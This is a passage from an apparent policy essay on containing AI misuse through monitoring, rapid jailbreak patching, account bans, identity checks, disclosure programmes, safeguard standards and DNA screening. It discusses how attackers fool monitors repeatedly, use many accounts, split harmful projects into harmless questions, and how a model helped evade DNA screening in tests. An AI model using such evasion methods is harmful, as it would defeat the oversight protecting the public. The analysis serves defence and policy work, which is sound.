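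The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on how many questions they need to ask, and falls to 40 percent if they need only ten. Redwood Research thinks a handful of very good answers probably would not help much with a biological weapon, but concedes that its conclusion might depend on this. If 200 people each tried to ask 100 questions, the chance that at least one finished unnoticed would be about 70 percent. The proposal therefore requires the company to close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations are open.

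The calculation also treats each question as a separate chance to catch the attacker, but someone who has worked out how to fool the monitors once may fool them every time. Redwood Research would test for this by having red teams of biologists and AI experts send about 50 varied requests to see whether they get caught. Smallpox supervisors similarly sent independent teams to check villages that searchers had already visited.

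### Repairing a jailbreak within hours

Developers can also try to block each new jailbreak soon after someone discovers it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as an alternative to building a model that resists every jailbreak. The researchers started with a single successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each example, and used the variations to retrain a classifier that screens users' requests.

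Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions less than 1/15 as often. Much of this drop came from the variations, since the average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12 percent without them and about 1.3 percent with them. The classifier refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

The researchers prepared the modified attacks in advance, so the experiment did not include an attacker who studied the repaired classifier and tried again. This matters because, as *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes, an attacker learns something from each refusal, while a fixed defence is not updated with what those attempts reveal about the attacker.

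Some companies now update their defences continuously. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that generates about 4,000 training examples for each new threat and retrains a small classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. To limit false positives, the system also trains the classifier on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

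People at Sangfor still have to confirm each threat and supply at least 30 examples, so the work starts only after somebody notices the problem. Suppose attackers need f days on average to find a working jailbreak, and the jailbreak then works for r days before the company fixes it. The share of time during which attackers have a working jailbreak is

r / (f + r).

If attackers take 30 days to find a new jailbreak after the last one is fixed, they have a working jailbreak 32 percent of the time when each one lasts two weeks, and 3 percent when each lasts one day. But if the company takes 60 days to notice a jailbreak and one day to fix it, each one lasts 61 days and the share is 67 percent. Cutting the repair time from a day to an hour would barely change that.

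In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the fix would come too late.

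### Why identity checks matter as much as better filters

A ban does little if the banned person can open another account. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. After a failure without a ban, the attacker is back where they started. The chance S that an account succeeds before the company bans it is therefore

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

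which gives

S = p / (p + d − pd).

If p is 0.001 and d is 0.05, S is about 2 percent. Without bans, the same attacker could make 1,000 attempts and have a 63 percent chance of success. An attacker with n accounts has a chance of

1 − (1 − S)ⁿ,

which reaches 50 percent with 35 accounts. The next table shows how this changes if the company improves its filter or its detection.

| Defence | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed for a 50% chance |
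|---|---|---|
| p = 0.001, d = 0.05 | 1.96% | 35 |
| Filter twice as good (p = 0.0005) | 0.99% | 70 |
| Bans twice as likely (d = 0.1) | 0.99% | 70 |
| Filter ten times as good (p = 0.0001) | 0.20% | 347 |

An attacker can offset a tenfold improvement in a filter by opening ten times as many accounts. Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one scheme against Anthropic. With that many accounts, an attacker would almost certainly succeed even against the best filter in the table.

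Identity checks make each new account more expensive. With the first set of figures, an attacker needs 51 accounts on average. Those cost about $100 in total if a new account costs $2, but about $10,000 if the attacker has to buy a stolen identity for $200 for each one.

The formula assumes that p stays the same, but attackers learn from failures and can practise on other models first. It also leaves out honest users. Suppose a company handles ten million harmless requests a day and wrongly refuses one in 2,000. If it banned the user after 5 percent of those refusals, it would wrongly ban 250 accounts a day. The company would therefore need an appeals process and people to review bans, and both would cost more as d rises.

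### Letting verified experts in

Identity checks can also reduce false positives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that a model refuse sensitive questions by default and answer them for users with the right credentials. In biology, anyone could ask about basic facts, laboratory protocols would require proof of identity, and the riskiest topics would require a biosafety certificate. This would also hinder attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking questions, because they would need credentials for the sensitive parts.

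Wybitul estimates that a one-time identity check costs under $2 per user and that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. A biosafety certificate is much harder to get, and researchers in some countries have no equivalent. Wybitul suggests that companies approve these researchers individually until a better system exists.

OpenAI already runs such a programme for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for a whole team, and users who further prove they are defenders can get more access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes plans to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams, along with a more permissive model called GPT-5.4-Cyber.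 OECD's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) reports that a more capable version followed in August, also with tiered access.

Anthropic has been stricter with the general public. It expects Fable 5 to block work such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems, until the company can better limit access to "known good actors". A small software team will have legitimate requests blocked, while a criminal may switch to a weaker model. Tiered access reduces the conflict if getting verified takes a few minutes, but not if it requires a contract with a large company.

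Verification confirms a user's identity but not their intent. In biology, the people best able to misuse a model are trained scientists, who would pass most checks. Criminals can also steal a verified account or buy access from a reseller. But a verified user takes a greater risk by misusing a model, since the company can give investigators a real name.

Linking names to questions creates a privacy risk. A doctor, journalist or dissident may have good reasons to ask questions that they would not want an employer or government to see. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse conversations without exposing individual users. Redwood Research accepts some removal of personal details but thinks people should expect that their questions to powerful models are not private.

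Lasting control also depends on how long a company keeps conversations. Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days, so an attacker who takes one step every two months could escape a search for patterns. Keeping everything for years would catch more such attackers but would expose far more honest users if someone stole the records. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones longer, with outside auditors checking how many the company flags. This works only as well as the first round of flagging, because the company cannot recheck a conversation it has deleted.

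### Reporting what others find

Outside researchers find many jailbreaks that companies miss, but most developers give researchers no proper way to report them. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reviewed the available reporting programmes in AI Frontiers in August 2026. At Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, any programmes for reporting security flaws covered conventional problems, such as access to another user's account, but excluded jailbreaks.

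OpenAI and Anthropic paid for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from accepted participants who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms prohibited participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without its consent. Such agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company that the same technique works on its model. By contrast, anyone could take part in Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks. Participants could warn other companies, and could publish after agreeing on the timing, but Anthropic did not pay them.

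Serious reports made outside these programmes can fail to get a substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that legal risk discourages companies from responding, because a record of a known weakness could help a victim sue. Both have an interest in better treatment for jailbreak researchers, but anyone can check most of their evidence against the companies' published rules.

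They propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at once, allow time for a fix and then let the researcher publish. It would also report how long each company took to fix its models. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports into CERT/CC's process, but AI companies can ignore them.

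CNAS would give the US government the central role. CAISI and the National Security Agency would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead. This arrangement would give officials better information, but foreign companies and researchers might hesitate to send their most dangerous findings to an American intelligence agency.

Either body would need skilled staff. It would also need secure storage, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing, and it would have to check for false reports. *CAITLYN* (2026), a study of a system that writes its own defences, warns that an attacker could submit fabricated samples to a shared library. Every company that trained on them might then block harmless requests.

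Sharing information about jailbreaks also raises an antitrust question, because the law restricts agreements between competitors. US authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to violate antitrust law, and details of a jailbreak and its fix resemble such information. Agreements to delay a release, raise prices or refuse the same customers are much riskier. The companies could reduce the legal risk by sending technical reports through an independent body that keeps commercial plans out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already has an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the Forum to publish how much the companies use the agreement.

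### A minimum for every provider

Sharing repairs helps only if every company applies them. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58. It found none for Fable 5, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not raise the attacker's cost of getting help that both models can give, because the attacker could use Grok 4.5 instead. If every hosted model reached Fable 5's level, that cost would rise at least 240-fold by these estimates.

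FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists the attacks a model should withstand using defences that other developers already run. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it for the models they buy and use the results to decide which models need closer testing. Companies that fall short would have to pay for engineers and computing power, and their customers would probably have more harmless requests refused.

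Developers might also train their models to resist the listed attacks without making them much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to keep adding attacks, which helps only if it finds new ones about as quickly as criminals do. A bigger gap is that no standard for hosted services applies to open-weight models on private computers, so attackers can ignore the minimum if those models already meet their needs.

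### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems from attack. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The code, as quoted by METR, requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

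California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

These rules focus on very large harms. Blockport reports that OpenAI's framework counts a risk as systemic if one incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Millions of small frauds could cost more than that without any of them qualifying. Neither law sets a minimum number of hours that safeguards must withstand expert attack, so a company can comply without showing that its model is hard to jailbreak.

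The United States has no equivalent federal law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation to test models and sets up a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The government can still act abruptly under older laws, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5.

OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory rules based on what models can do, and supports state laws until then. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Both companies already have strong safeguards, so a legal minimum would cost rivals with weaker safeguards more. It would also stop a company from gaining customers by spending less on safety.

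### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) concludes that companies cannot in practice stop sophisticated people from misusing AI, because those people can use open models. It argues that governments should concentrate on the effects of misuse. An attacker with a jailbroken model still needs materials, money or a vulnerable target, and other people control many of those.

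For biological weapons, one such defence is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually needs to buy fragments, as the researchers who recreated horsepox did. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This works even if the buyer used stolen model weights on a private computer.

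Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily for years. They pay for software and expert review of possible matches, and the screening delays some legitimate research. A buyer may still find a supplier that does not screen, and AI can help someone evade screening, as Opus 4.8 did in Anthropic's tests. Suppliers therefore have to update their software to catch new designs, much as AI companies update their classifiers. Screening also cannot stop someone from collecting pathogens from nature.

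The equivalent for hacking is repairing software faster. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicts that advanced hacking abilities will spread beyond a few American laboratories and recommends giving more defenders access to AI tools. Rescorla agrees that these tools can help secure software, but thinks they currently help attackers more and may do so for some time.

A quick repair can also be inadequate. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing the same programs. After the defender changed the code, the attacker still won 115 of 117 rounds. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 separate trials, and the attacker could see every repair. Still, defenders should attack their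 own patches before relying on them, even though this uses time they are trying to save.

### Harms with no acceptable rate

A regulator could limit the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack, even though it could not announce an acceptable number of attacks. The limit would have to be above zero, because zero would require withdrawing every capable model, including released models that nobody can recall. It would also have to cover the whole industry. If each of ten companies ran an independent risk of 0.1 percent a year, the combined risk would be about 1 percent a year, or 18 percent over twenty years.

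Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, so companies have to use strict conditions for going ahead. METR found that nine of the twelve companies had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold. As of August 2026, OpenAI had paused its largest training run of this kind as its models reached that threshold for hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It had not said when the run would resume.

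Companies and governments have three main ways to prevent a catastrophe without relying on a filter.

| Option | Who favours it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Anthropic, for Mythos; US officials, for Fable 5 in June 2026 | Works at once for every danger, including unknown ones | Lasts only until another developer releases a similar model |
| Remove the knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues; Redwood Research, for biology | Also protects stolen and published weights | Unsuitable for hacking, and users can supply missing documents |
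| Restrict materials | Biosecurity specialists; consistent with Rescorla's focus on the effects of misuse | Works whichever model the attacker used | No use against attacks that need only software |

These options work well together for biology. Redwood Research suggests leaving dangerous biology out of the general model and offering a separate model to verified users at perhaps five times the price. DNA suppliers would screen all orders, including those from people who never used either model. An attacker would need to get past each measure, although a dishonest expert with a well-equipped laboratory might manage it.

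Developers cannot remove hacking knowledge from a model without ruining it for ordinary programming, and hacking requires no physical materials that could be restricted. The remaining option is to withhold the model for a limited time, which is worthwhile if defenders use that time to repair software. Anthropic took this approach when it released Mythos only to a selected group. This disadvantages everyone outside that group, including small companies that attackers may target first.

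### How control decays

Ceylon ended routine malaria spraying when it had very few cases left, and the disease came back. The low number was a result of the spraying, but it made the spraying look unnecessary. A company that records few serious jailbreaks could make the same mistake and move its safety staff to other work.

Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to investment, so if a company stopped investing, its next model would probably be easier to break, even if that model were better in other ways.

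Attention can fade even while funding continues. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, and that even a perfect classifier is useless if misconfigured. For example, a wrong setting left Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers off for its contractors for eleven months. Regular test requests through every route available to users would probably have exposed the fault much sooner.

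Malaria programmes also lost ground where mosquitoes and parasites developed resistance before health workers measured it. An AI company can similarly miss changes in attackers' methods if it keeps running the same automated tests. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a defence can be fitted too closely to such tests, so that its scores improve while it remains vulnerable to new attacks. They recommend regular attacks by human red-teamers, who cost more but can follow attackers' current methods.

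Several measurements would give early warning of decay.

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Spending on safeguards falls while use of the models grows | Lost funding |
| Flagged conversations wait longer for review | Too few staff |
| Harmless test requests that should trigger a filter get through | A broken or disabled filter |
| Outsiders discover a growing share of serious misuse | Weak monitoring |
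| Red-teamers need fewer hours to find a universal jailbreak | Attackers have adapted |
| A repaired jailbreak works on the next model | Repairs do not carry over |
| Stolen verified accounts become cheaper | Weak identity checks |
| DNA suppliers miss more test orders | Outdated screening |

A bad result can have an innocent explanation. Outsiders may find more misuse because a company has started paying them to look, and red-teamers may work faster because it has given them more access. Regulators would therefore need to know how the company ran each test and whether its methods had changed. They would also need to run some tests themselves, because a company's reports may be too favourable, as supervisors' reports were after India's first smallpox search.
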